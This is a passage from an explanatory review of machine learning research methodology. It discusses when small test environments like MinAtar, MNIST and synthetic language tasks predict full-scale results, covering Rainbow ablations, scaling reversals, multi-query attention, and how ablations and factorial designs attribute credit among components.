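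The basic rules of each game stay the same, and three of the five still get harder as the player improves. Young and Tian also added randomness to prevent an agent from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. With probability 0.1, the game repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. The agents still found some of the strategies known from the full games, such as clearing a path through one side of the bricks in *Breakout* to trap the ball above them.

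Because MinAtar takes less compute than Atari, Young and Tian could train 30 seeds for each agent and game, over a wide range of learning rates. Other researchers now use MinAtar for experiments that would take too much compute on Atari. For example, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) uses the full Atari games for its main results and the miniature MinAtar versions for its ablations.

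### Rainbow on Atari and on small tasks

A repeated study of a DeepMind agent called Rainbow shows how far conclusions from small tasks match those from large ones. Rainbow builds on DQN, which trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN stores its past experience and trains on random samples from it. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six published additions:

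- Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates gives a number that is too high.
- Prioritised replay trains more often on experiences that the agent predicted badly.
- A dueling network estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action.
- Multi-step learning counts the actual rewards over several steps (three in Rainbow) before relying on an estimate.
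- Distributional learning predicts a range of possible future rewards with their probabilities, instead of only the average.
- Noisy nets add adjustable randomness to the network itself, in place of occasional random actions.

Rainbow had a median score of 223 per cent across 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human expert. DQN scored 79 per cent, and the best agent that added only one technique to DQN scored 164 per cent. Hessel and colleagues then removed one addition at a time from Rainbow. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning lowered the score most, followed by distributional learning. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning made little difference to the median. They suspected that double Q-learning was redundant because Rainbow's distributions stop at a reward of 10, which already prevents very high estimates.

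Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether Hessel and colleagues would have reached the same conclusions on small tasks. They used MinAtar and four classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, landing a spacecraft and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The table shows the compute needed to test one version of the agent, estimated from their running times.

| | Time per run | Runs per task | Total |
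|---|---|---|---|
| Four control problems | 10 to 30 minutes | 100 | 100 processor hours |
| Five MinAtar games | 12 hours | 10 | 600 GPU hours |
| 57 Atari games | 5 days | 5 | 34,200 GPU hours |

At five runs per game, Rainbow and its six ablations would take 27 years on one graphics processor for Atari. The same seven versions would take under six months on MinAtar, even with twice as many runs per game. The Atari figure leaves out tuning, and it may also be low, since Hessel and colleagues reported about 10 days per run on their own hardware.

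With 10 seeds on the control problems, the confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion. Obando-Ceron and Castro raised the number to 100, which narrows an interval by a factor of about three.

The main conclusion held, in that an agent with all six additions was the best choice overall. The importance of each addition varied from task to task, as it had on Atari. The ranking of the additions changed more. For each small task, Obando-Ceron and Castro listed the two additions that mattered most to Rainbow:

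| Addition | Effect of removing it on Atari | Small tasks where it was in the top two (of nine) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step learning | Large drop | 8 |
| Prioritised replay | Large drop | 0 |
| Distributional learning | Next largest drop | 5 |
| Noisy nets | Some drop | 3 |
| Dueling network | Little change | 2 |
| Double Q-learning | Little change | 0 |

A team that tested only on the small tasks would have been right about multi-step learning and double Q-learning. It would probably have considered prioritised replay a minor part of Rainbow, although on Atari it was one of the two most important parts. Prioritised replay did help several other agents on the same small tasks, so its low ranking in Rainbow on those tasks seems to depend on the other components it was combined with as well as on the size of the task.

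Distributional learning also behaved differently, sometimes lowering performance when added to plain DQN, as on the double pendulum and the miniature *Freeway*. The original paper still lists it as one of the two most helpful additions to plain DQN on both the pole and the spacecraft. Castro (2021) therefore overstated the problem in *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research*, a summary for general readers, by writing that distributional learning helped on the control problems only in combination with another addition.

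Because small tasks take little compute, Obando-Ceron and Castro could also try changing DQN's optimizer and loss. DQN traditionally used the RMSProp optimizer and the Huber loss, an error formula that gives less weight to large errors. When they switched to a newer optimizer, Adam, and the ordinary squared error, DQN improved greatly on every small task and sometimes beat full Rainbow. The new pair was also clearly better when they tested it on 60 Atari games with five runs each. The Huber loss did tend to do better with RMSProp, so the original choice had made sense, but researchers kept the Huber loss after RMSProp was out of date.

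The study is a generous test of what a small laboratory could have found in 2017 using small tasks, because all six additions had already succeeded on Atari. Obando-Ceron and Castro acknowledge that revisiting a result is much easier than discovering it.

### Artificial languages for language models

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) makes the same argument for language models. Academic researchers often compare designs by training models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. Allen-Zhu argues that this scale is too small to be informative and too large to repeat. New designs often gain about 2 percentage points on a benchmark, but changing the random seed or data order can move the score by 2 to 4 points.

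Models of this size also lack some of the skills on which researchers want to compare designs. Suppose a text gives the birth years of three people, then says that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The models do no better than guessing when asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. If two designs both perform at that level, their scores can't show which is better at reasoning.

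Allen-Zhu therefore trains much smaller models, with 8 or 12 layers, on artificial data that contains one skill in large quantities. There are five tasks:

- Depo measures depth of reasoning. The model reads a scrambled set of links, such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C", and has to name the item several links after a given one without writing down the steps between.
- Brevo measures breadth. The model has to trace every item that a given item depends on, along several branches at once.
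- Capo measures how many facts about invented people a model can store per parameter.
- Mano tests whether a model can use facts it has memorised. It has to calculate expressions such as (5 × 7) + (3 − 9) in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 22, where the answer is 6.
- Lano tests whether a model can learn an invented grammar with deeply nested rules.

Two designs that score within 2 points of each other on real text can score 90 per cent and 5 per cent on these tasks. Allen-Zhu compares the tasks to the frictionless planes of physics, which make a law easier to see by leaving out everything else.

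The tasks led to a new component, the Canon layer. In a Transformer, information passes between tokens only through attention, a mechanism that can search the whole text. Using it to fetch something from the previous word is wasteful. A Canon layer does this directly by adding to each token's internal representation h a weighted sum of that token's and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

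The learned weights w add about 0.5 per cent more parameters to the small models. In one version of Depo with questions of up to eight links, an ordinary Transformer scored close to zero on four-link questions. With Canon layers, it answered more than half of the eight-link questions correctly.

One reason for caution is that Allen-Zhu designed both the tasks and the layer. Young and Tian say one advantage of Atari is that its games came from outside the field, because researchers who build their own tests may favour problems that suit their method. A task full of short links between neighbouring items could easily suit a layer that connects neighbours. A harder version of Depo partly addresses this concern. Each link takes up 10 to 14 tokens, far more than the layer can span, yet models that failed completely without Canon layers reached high accuracy with them. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language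 Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) provides better evidence, because the predictions largely held for models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on real text. Each small run had cost 100 to 1,000 times less than these larger ones.

Results on artificial data are still noisy. On Mano, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, even with two seeds and four learning rates. Allen-Zhu therefore tested every design at several model sizes and levels of difficulty and looked for a consistent pattern. Training time was fixed, so a design with a low score learns the skill slowly but may still be able to learn it.

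### Should every good idea work on handwritten digits?

The essay *Omniscaling to MNIST* argues for an extreme form of the preference for small tests. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and sorting them into ten classes is among the easiest standard tasks in machine learning. The essay, written by an AI safety researcher, proposes choosing research projects by the rule that good ideas "omniscale", meaning that they work for all model sizes, subjects and training methods. By this rule, an idea that fails on MNIST is bad, and one that works may be good and deserves a more realistic test.

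Small test environments are attractive partly because experiments in them run quickly. The author's code trains 256 MNIST models on one graphics processor in 15 seconds. Small environments are also meant to guard against ideas that work only because of some peculiarity of today's language models and would fail on different future systems.

The author used MNIST in three projects. In one, a language model trained on number sequences from another model picked up that model's preference for a particular animal, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. To test whether this was specific to language models, the team tried small networks that classify MNIST digits. They reproduced the effect, which suggested that it is a general property of neural networks.

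The essay also lists famous methods that MNIST experiments helped establish, including convolutional networks, dropout and the Adam optimizer. This list is weak evidence for the rule because it contains only successes. To show how often the rule goes wrong, someone would have to count the good ideas that failed on MNIST.

The author admits that the omniscaling assumption is false. A good learner exploits the particular structure of its data, and language has structure that pictures of digits lack. For example, language is made of discrete symbols and is far more varied. Some properties appear only in large models, and studying how an AI system writes software requires one that can. The author still recommends the rule as a habit of mind, and thinks it is more useful if future AI differs greatly from today's models.

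A commenter on *Omniscaling to MNIST* objected that MNIST is far too easy. Logistic regression, a statistical method much simpler than a neural network, can solve it, so MNIST networks often do nothing interesting. Many good ideas help only on harder problems, so a researcher who follows the rule will throw them away, and many other methods work only on very easy data. The commenter recommended slightly harder image collections, on which training still takes seconds.

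### Using toy tests to reject ideas

Methods tuned on toy tasks often fail on real ones, and Hugging Face had the same experience with its small ablations. The usual reply, which the MNIST essay also gives, is that researchers should use toy tests to reject ideas, not to certify them. Young and Tian likewise offer MinAtar as a way to check an intuition, and Obando-Ceron and Castro say they are not calling for less emphasis on large benchmarks.

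*Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, an essay of advice to newcomers, describes one of the author's own projects, which relied on Bayesian neural networks. These networks are supposed to represent the uncertainty in their predictions. The project failed after several months. An engineer at the same institute later found that many of these methods, including the one used in the project, often failed to approximate simple probability distributions in four dimensions. Testing this early would have saved most of the work. The author later added a note saying that results on toy examples are not enough by themselves, and credited the point to the researcher Scott Emmons.

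A toy test can be a useful filter even if most of the ideas that pass it are bad. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and its toy test passes 80 per cent of good ideas and 30 per cent of bad ones. Then 8 good ideas and 27 bad ones go on to the expensive test. Only 23 per cent of these are good, but the team has avoided 65 expensive tests and lost only 2 good ideas.

Now suppose that only 40 per cent of good ideas pass, because the rest help only on harder problems. The team loses 6 of its 10 good ideas, and 9 per cent of the rejected ideas are good, almost the same share as before the test, so the filter is close to useless. The case for rejecting ideas this way therefore depends on how often good ideas fail, which is hard to measure because researchers rarely run a large test of an idea that failed a small one.

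*Revisiting Rainbow* contains one probable example. Munchausen reinforcement learning, a 2020 method, changes the reward according to how likely the agent was to choose its action. One agent that used it, M-IQN, set a new record on Atari. But Obando-Ceron and Castro tested M-IQN on the control problems and MinAtar and found little or no improvement over the same agent without the change. A team that required success on small tasks first might have dropped the method.

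Failure on a toy task is a better reason to reject the Bayesian networks than to reject the Munchausen idea. A method meant to approximate complicated distributions should also manage simple ones, so failing on a simple case contradicts the claim made for it. The Munchausen idea doesn't imply that an agent using it will get better at balancing a pole. Before running a toy test, researchers can ask whether their explanation of why the idea works also applies to the toy task. If it doesn't, a failure there is only weak evidence against the idea.

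### What a small environment can leave out

Designers of small test environments often remove noise first, because a clean task is easier to interpret. But Osband and colleagues repeated their basic tasks with random errors added to the rewards. In the simplest task, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the largest errors have a standard deviation of 10. However, they used only four seeds per noise level, and errors in real data are rarely so regular.

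Simplifying an environment can also remove the problem that a component was designed to solve. DQN uses a slowly updated copy of its network, called the target network, to stabilize learning on Atari games. In preliminary experiments on the simpler MinAtar games, Young and Tian removed the target network and found no significant difference. Perhaps learning is less unstable there because the inputs are simple and the rewards are small and regular.

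Small tasks are usually also short. The pole-balancing problem ends after at most 200 steps. An Atari game in the Rainbow study could last up to 108,000 frames, or 27,000 decisions, since the agent chose a new action every fourth frame. A 200-step task is therefore a poor test of a method for connecting an action with a reward thousands of steps later.

The data are also less varied. Allen-Zhu trains a separate model for each artificial task, whereas a real language model has to learn facts, grammar and reasoning from the same mixed text and store them in the same parameters. A design might do well on all five tasks separately and still do badly when the skills have to share a limited number of parameters.

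In a small environment, memory limits may disappear altogether. DQN on Atari stores its last million experiences, which take about 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. In the pole-balancing task, each observation is only four numbers, so the 50,000 stored experiences fit into roughly a megabyte. An idea that requires an agent to store and search all its past experiences would look practical on the pole-balancing task but might be impractical on Atari. Small tasks can also hide the benefit of an idea that saves memory. Some alternatives to the Transformer compress all the preceding text into a memory of fixed size, which saves a great deal on very long documents. Allen-Zhu's tasks use texts of a few thousand tokens at most, where that saving hardly matters.

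## The view that only tests near full scale count

A small environment can leave out several things, including memory limits, so some researchers conclude that an idea for large models is proven only once it works in a model near the size people will use.

### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern in field after field over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Later, a more general method that uses search or learning and far more computation overtakes the program. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years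 later.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if the available compute were fixed, although it grows enormously in slightly more time than a typical project takes. He doesn't discuss the size of experiments, but his explanation implies that tests with little compute favour ideas that help when compute is scarce, which often include built-in knowledge.

In the essay, Sutton picks striking cases and doesn't count the built-in ideas that lasted. He does mention that modern image networks still use convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. His argument also gives more reason to test an idea at several levels of compute, to see whether its advantage shrinks, than to run one very large test.

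In a March 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, said that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them. A team tries an idea at one size and then at larger ones, and checks whether the results stay on a smooth curve. For some changes they have stayed very close to it. But Douglas said that "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales", and that nobody knows in advance which ones will. He gave this as a reason to keep paying for very large runs, since a team that improves only its small models may drift towards methods that stop working at larger scales.

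Douglas gave no examples or numbers, and he had worked mostly on making models run faster, with pre-training as a sideline. His testimony is still useful because laboratories rarely publish their failures. He doesn't dismiss small experiments, and said the best researchers he had seen stood out for how quickly they could run them.

### How a real gain can vanish

A gain can disappear when a model is trained on more data. Suppose a designer builds rules about word endings into a language model. With ten million words of training text, the model sees many word forms only once or twice, and the rules help. With trillions of words, it sees the same forms thousands of times and can learn the rules from the text. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found something similar when it measured how closely activity inside image networks resembles activity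 in the primate visual system. Convolutional networks showed a high resemblance even before training, while less constrained designs needed much more data to reach it. Larger data sets eventually narrowed the difference. This is only indirect support for the mechanism, because resemblance to a brain is not the same as accuracy.

Abundant data also removes the need for protection against overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns. Dropout, a common protection, switches off random units of the network during training. It is most useful when the model goes over a small data set many times. For example, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) used no such protection while training models on 34 billion tokens of web text, then applied dropout when training them further on specific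 tasks, one of which had a very small data set. A better form of dropout might therefore improve results on the small Penn Treebank data set but not help a large language model's main training run.

A gain can also disappear because another trick has already supplied it. Each Transformer layer applies a simple activation function, traditionally ReLU. A gated unit instead computes two versions of its input and multiplies them, so that one controls how much of the other passes through. When Narang and colleagues replaced ReLU with a gated unit called GeGLU in 2021, the loss fell from 1.838 to 1.792, and the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 71.7 to 76.0. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested GeGLU again in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026) and found a gain of 0.05 percentage points, far below the noise. Their baseline already contained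 SwiGLU, a close relative that had done just as well as GeGLU in the 2021 tests. Their models were also larger, but the better baseline is enough to explain the result. A large laboratory's recipe contains many such tricks, so a new idea is more likely to overlap with something in that recipe than with something in a plain test model.

### How a benefit can appear only at scale

Multi-query attention is an example of the reverse. In ordinary attention, each token has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the model compares its query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the matches into weights and takes the weighted average of those tokens' values. A Transformer does this in several parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

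During training, the model has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. But it generates text one token at a time, and for each token the hardware must load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed that attention heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. With eight heads, this cuts the stored keys and values to an eighth.

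Shazeer worked out how much memory traffic each arithmetic operation causes during writing. For a text of n tokens, a network of width d with h heads, and b texts written at the same time, the amounts are roughly:

- ordinary attention: n/d + 1/b
- multi-query attention: n/(dh) + 1/d + 1/b

With d = 1,024, h = 8 and b = 128, the two values are about 0.02 and 0.01 for a text of 16 tokens, both low enough that memory hardly matters. For 1,024 tokens, they are about 1.0 and 0.13. Hardware can do arithmetic a hundred times faster than it moves data, so at a value near 1 it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

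Shazeer then trained translation models with 211 million parameters. The times below are in microseconds per token, and the translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation:

| | Ordinary attention | Multi-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Writing time (decoder) | 46 | 3.8 |
| Translation score | 26.7 | 26.5 |

Sharing one set of keys and values across all heads makes generating text 12 times faster, but it saves almost no training time and makes translations very slightly worse. A researcher who compared only training time and quality would have dropped the idea. The benefit grows with the length of the text and the size of the model. Hugging Face calculates that a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B and separate keys and values for each of its 64 heads would need 20 gigabytes to store them for one text of 8,192 tokens. Sharing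 one set would reduce that to about 0.3 gigabytes.

Shazeer found the speed-up with models that took about two hours to train, because he measured how long they took to generate text. The example shows that small tests often measure the wrong thing, and changing what a test measures is easier than doing enormous runs.

Small tests also helped improve the method. *GQA* (2023) proposed a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. In Hugging Face's tests on a model with about 1.2 billion parameters and 32 heads, one or two shared sets of keys and values did clearly worse than 32 separate sets, while four, eight or sixteen did about as well. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* announcement reports that grouped sharing also matched ordinary attention in a 3-billion-parameter test.

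Sometimes a team adopts a change without support from its own small test. Training texts often consist of several unrelated documents joined together, and document masking stops the model from attending across the joins. Hugging Face saw practically no difference when it tested masking on texts of about 4,000 tokens. It used masking anyway, because it planned to extend the model's context to 64,000 tokens and Meta had reported significant benefits at long lengths for Llama 3.

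### Two studies from Google

Narang and colleagues wanted to know why so few of the many proposed changes to the Transformer had caught on. They implemented 51 variants in one code base and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters. They kept the hyperparameters the same, with few exceptions, and tried to hold either the parameter count or the amount of arithmetic roughly constant. They trained each model on web text and then on three language tasks, and separately trained each design on translation.

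Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and a few of those differences could be noise. The clear improvements were mostly small changes such as a new activation function, designs that had more parameters or trained more slowly, and methods whose inventors had used the same code base. To check its implementations, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the implementation was correct.

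Fixed hyperparameters favour the baseline, because people had already tuned its settings. Narang and colleagues answered that a really useful change should not need retuning, and tested this on one design, the Universal Transformer. After 25 attempts at retuning, its loss had fallen from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. That is reasonable evidence about one design out of dozens. The study shows that gains often fail to carry over to someone else's code, but it does not show whether they carry over to larger models, because every comparison used roughly one model size.

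Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, did vary the size. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same text and for the same number of steps. They concluded that the best design changes with scale and that the ordinary Transformer improves most reliably as it grows. Their main example is the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed. These are its SuperGLUE scores:

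| Size (parameters) | Ordinary Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 to 19 million) | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60 to 79 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (0.7 to 1 billion) | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.2 to 2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The reversal is less impressive than it looks, because the early leads are only 0.2 and 0.9 points and the Evolved Transformer already trailed at the "small" size on the study's two other sets of language tests. Individual scores also seem noisy. A Transformer with gated units scored 4 points below the ordinary one at the "large" size but 1.4 points above it at XL. The clearest failure to scale is the Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute. Its loss improved by only 2.7 per cent from base to large, compared with 8.4 per cent for the ordinary Transformer. But the Performer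 was behind at every size, so researchers would have rejected it after a small test as well.

One of the study's largest models gave a misleading result. The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many sub-networks and sends each token to only one or a few of them. The version with 30 billion parameters scored 75.2, slightly below the 75.8 of a version with 4 billion. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled it up poorly and asked readers not to trust the result. Mixtures of experts have since become common among the largest models. Kimi K2, for instance, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Anyone who had trusted the 2022 result would have dropped a very good idea because of one badly configured large run.

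### What later work found

Two of the changes that beat the baseline at 223 million parameters in 2021, SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation called RMS norm, are now standard in models hundreds of times larger. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that small tests are no guide to large models. A strict version of the claim would also make today's full-scale results useless for next year's larger models, yet researchers keep reusing the same components.

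Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated the 2021 exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications, using models of 1.2 billion parameters and one shared recipe. They trained the baseline with three seeds, and its average score over 12 tests varied by about 0.2 percentage points. Six modifications appeared to help, but with 19 tested at once, a few will look good by luck. Only two gains remained after a strict correction for this. Softpick, which sets the weaker attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves one of the normalisation steps in each layer, gained 0.7.

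The team then trained some of the models again at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm broke down with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of its type of normalisation, which lets the numbers inside the network grow from layer to layer. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24, which was apparently enough to make training unstable. Retuning might have prevented this, but the team kept the training recipe fixed.

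The seven other promising candidates all beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and two clear failures failed again. The order of the seven changed a lot, with Softpick falling from first place to sixth. All seven comparisons depend on a single run of the larger baseline, so an unlucky seed in that run would make every candidate look better than it is. But the gains are several times the noise measured at the smaller size, so the candidates probably do beat the baseline. In this study the smaller models were good at showing which changes help but poor at ranking them, and their results did not reveal that one change would fail to train.

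### What a full-scale test can't show

Most of those 19 results come from one seed each. Eight more runs at 1.2 billion parameters would have brought each of the four other apparent improvements to three seeds, but that exceeded the study's budget. Each run takes about 16 hours on eight processors.

At full scale the problem is far worse. Hugging Face published the compute used for SmolLM3:

| | GPU hours |
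|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 |
| Ablations for the main stage of training | 69,120 |
| Ablations for the later stage | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

Testing ten of the company's design choices at full scale, by removing each in turn and training every version with three seeds, would take 33 runs, including three of the unaltered model. Each run would occupy 384 GPUs for 30 days, so doing them one after another would take about two years and eight months and use 9.1 million GPU hours. SmolLM3 is a small model, and for the largest models a team usually gets a single run that contains every change at once. That run is the test most relevant to the final product, but it is also the most confounded, because nobody can tell from it which changes helped.

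### A series of runs of increasing size

Laboratories deal with this by running ablations at small scale and using larger runs to check that the surviving changes still work. Suppose a team does 100 runs that each use 1 unit of compute, 20 that use 10 units and 4 that use 100 units, before a final run that uses 1,000. The preliminary runs use 700 units in total, less than the final run alone. With the 100 smallest runs, the team can try several seeds and remove parts one at a time. The larger preliminary runs can show whether a gain is shrinking as models grow, but predicting the final result from them requires an extrapolation that may fail.

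Hugging Face's compute budget looks similar. Its more than 100 ablations together used 42 per cent as much compute as the main run, so the average one used at most 1/240 as much. The company describes two ways to reduce the compute a test needs: train the full-sized model for less time, or train a smaller model. Hugging Face took the first approach with 3-billion-parameter models, which it trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. Kimi K2's developers took the second for some of their ablations, using a model with 3 billion parameters, half a billion of them active for each token.

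Hugging Face uses small ablations much as other researchers use toy tests, to reject changes but not to give them final approval. If a change helps in a small ablation, Hugging Face advises testing it again with longer training and a model closer to the final one. Rejecting an idea because of a small ablation is riskier when the idea's benefit doesn't appear in the scores, as with multi-query attention.

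The series can still miss problems. HybridNorm passed at 1.2 billion parameters but failed at 3 billion, only two and a half times the size. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem its ablations had missed. The earlier tests still help when this happens, because a team that has tested every change separately can quickly list the parts it never tested and start looking for the fault there.

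## Whether removing parts one at a time shows what caused a gain

Testing each change separately makes faults easier to find, but it may not show how much each change contributed. A change's effect often depends on the other changes, so removing it from the new system can affect performance by a very different amount than adding it to the old one.

### One system, several answers

Suppose a new method consists of an idea and a trick, and a team has scores for all four versions:

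| | Without the trick | With the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Without the idea | 50 | 60 |
| With the idea | 52 | 70 |

Together, the idea and the trick raise the score by 20 points, from 50 to 70. In an ablation, the team starts from the full system and removes one part at a time. Removing the idea alone lowers the score to 60, and removing the trick alone lowers it to 52. These drops of 10 and 18 points add up to 28, which is more than the total gain. If the team starts from the old method instead, adding the idea alone gains 2 points and adding the trick alone gains 10, which add up to only 12.

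The sums differ because the idea and the trick each improve the score more when the other is present. If their effects were independent, the full system would score 50 + 2 + 10 = 62. It scores 70, and the extra 8 points are the interaction (70 − 60 − 52 + 50 = 8). Removing either part loses those 8 points, so summing the ablation losses counts them twice, while adding each part alone to the old method misses them.

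A team that wants to simplify its finished system needs the removal effects, 10 and 18. Someone who uses the old method and can adopt only one part needs the gains from adding each part alone, 2 and 10. The interaction is the extra gain from adopting both parts, beyond the sum of those two separate gains.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings, is one way to divide the credit. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the team could have added the parts. If the idea comes first, it contributes 2 points and the trick contributes 18. If the trick comes first, each contributes 10. The averages are 6 for the idea and 14 for the trick, which add up to the full gain of 20. But adding or removing the idea never changes this system's score by 6 points. It changes the score by 2 without the trick and by 10 with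 it.

Some orders may also be impossible because one part needs another to run. *DAGLoop* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, records which parts depend on which and tests only combinations that can run. It also proves that the scores of the baseline and the full system alone can't show whether the dependent part helps. Suppose the baseline scores 50 and the full system scores 70. If the baseline plus the first part scores 60, the second part adds 10 points, but if it scores 75, the second part lowers the score by 5.

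*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists removing parts as one of two common designs. In the other, a team starts from the baseline, adds the parts one after another and reports the gain at each step. Those gains always sum to the total, but each part's gain depends on the order. In this example, the idea adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes last, so a team can make its idea look better by adding it last.

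*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, points out that the interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose one change makes training 2 times as efficient, another makes it 3 times as efficient, and both together make it 6 times as efficient. Measured as increases over the baseline, the separate gains are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, but the joint gain is 5, so the interaction is 2. If the gains are multiplied instead, there is no interaction, because 2 × 3 = 6. Compute-equivalent gains are multipliers, so multiplication is the natural test for them.

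### Redundant parts and parts that look vital

Removing parts one at a time can make two useful parts both look unimportant. Suppose the old method scores 50, either of two parts raises it to 68, and both together raise it to 70. Removing either part lowers the score by only 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 20. Double Q-learning in the Rainbow agent may have looked unimportant for this reason, since another component already prevented very high estimates. The safe procedure is to remove one part and then run the ablation again on the smaller system.

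The opposite mistake, overstating a part's value, happens when a team has tuned everything else around that part. Suppose a normalisation step keeps training stable at the high learning rate a team has chosen. Without the step, training breaks down and the score falls from 70 to 20, so the step seems to be worth 50 points. At a lower learning rate, the system without it scores 66, which makes the step worth 4 points. The 4 is the better figure for judging whether the step was a good idea, while the 50 is what the finished system would lose if someone deleted the step and changed nothing else.

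Common advice about ablations makes this mistake likely. *NanoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system whose stored rule for designing ablations is to remove or simplify exactly one component and keep the optimizer, training schedule and data the same. This avoids confounds, but it leaves the reduced system with settings that suited the full one. The rule also forbids combining several changes in one ablation "because this makes attribution impossible". That is true of a single run, but measuring an interaction between components requires a planned set of combinations.

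Retuning after each removal is possible if the models are small. Gundlach and colleagues tried at least three learning rates for each altered version of their Transformer, and more if the default wasn't the best of them. They left most other settings alone, and they acknowledge that better ones could shrink the gaps they measured. For example, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto found in 2025 that the right settings make SGD, the simplest common optimizer, nearly as good as Adam for training Transformers. Many researchers had thought it was inherently worse. When Gundlach and colleagues used the recommended settings, SGD still needed 1.67 times as much compute.

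### The cost of testing combinations

An experiment that covers every combination of parts is called a full factorial. Two parts give 4 versions, and six give 64. Suppose a team has six parts, wants five seeds per version and runs 20 tuning trials for each seed:

| | Versions | Seeds | Tuning trials | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part at a time | 7 | 5 | 20 | 700 |
| Full factorial | 64 | 5 | 20 | 6,400 |

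The factorial takes about nine times as much compute, and it gives the average effect of each of the six parts, the 15 interactions between pairs and the 42 interactions among larger groups. Few teams have enough compute for this. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026), a paper on online platform experiments, notes that classical factorial designs usually have at most four factors.

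A full factorial takes too much compute for large language models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) first compares design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU hours, then combines the best ones and removes them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU hours. At 16,000 GPU hours each, all 64 versions would take more than a million GPU hours, even with a single seed and no retuning.

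A fractional factorial is a cheaper compromise, in which the team tests a carefully chosen share of the combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one to study an AI agent that writes the input files for GEOS, a program that simulates what happens underground. They had four additions to test:

- retrieval, a tool that searches the simulator's documentation by meaning
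- a final check that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files
- a validator that the agent can call while it works
- a memory sheet of common terms and patterns.

Four parts allow 16 combinations. Ho and colleagues ran the eight that contain an even number of parts, three times each. The scores measure how closely the agent's files match correct ones on 17 tasks, with 1 as a perfect match:

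| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.910 |
| Final check, memory | 0.919 |
| Validator, memory | 0.921 |
| Final check, validator | 0.917 |
| Retrieval, memory | 0.885 |
| Retrieval, final check | 0.857 |
| Retrieval, validator | 0.893 |
| All four | 0.885 |

Each part is present in four of the eight versions and absent from the other four. The versions with retrieval average 0.880 and those without it average 0.917, so retrieval lowered the average score by 0.037. The standard deviations that Ho and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 0.009 in this difference, so it is probably real. Each of the other three parts changed the average by 0.011 or less, which could be due to chance.

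The design halves the number of runs but loses information about interactions between parts. If retrieval and the final check interfered with each other, Ho and colleagues could not use these eight versions to distinguish that from an interaction between the validator and the memory sheet. They accepted this because the design still separates each part's average effect from the interactions between pairs.

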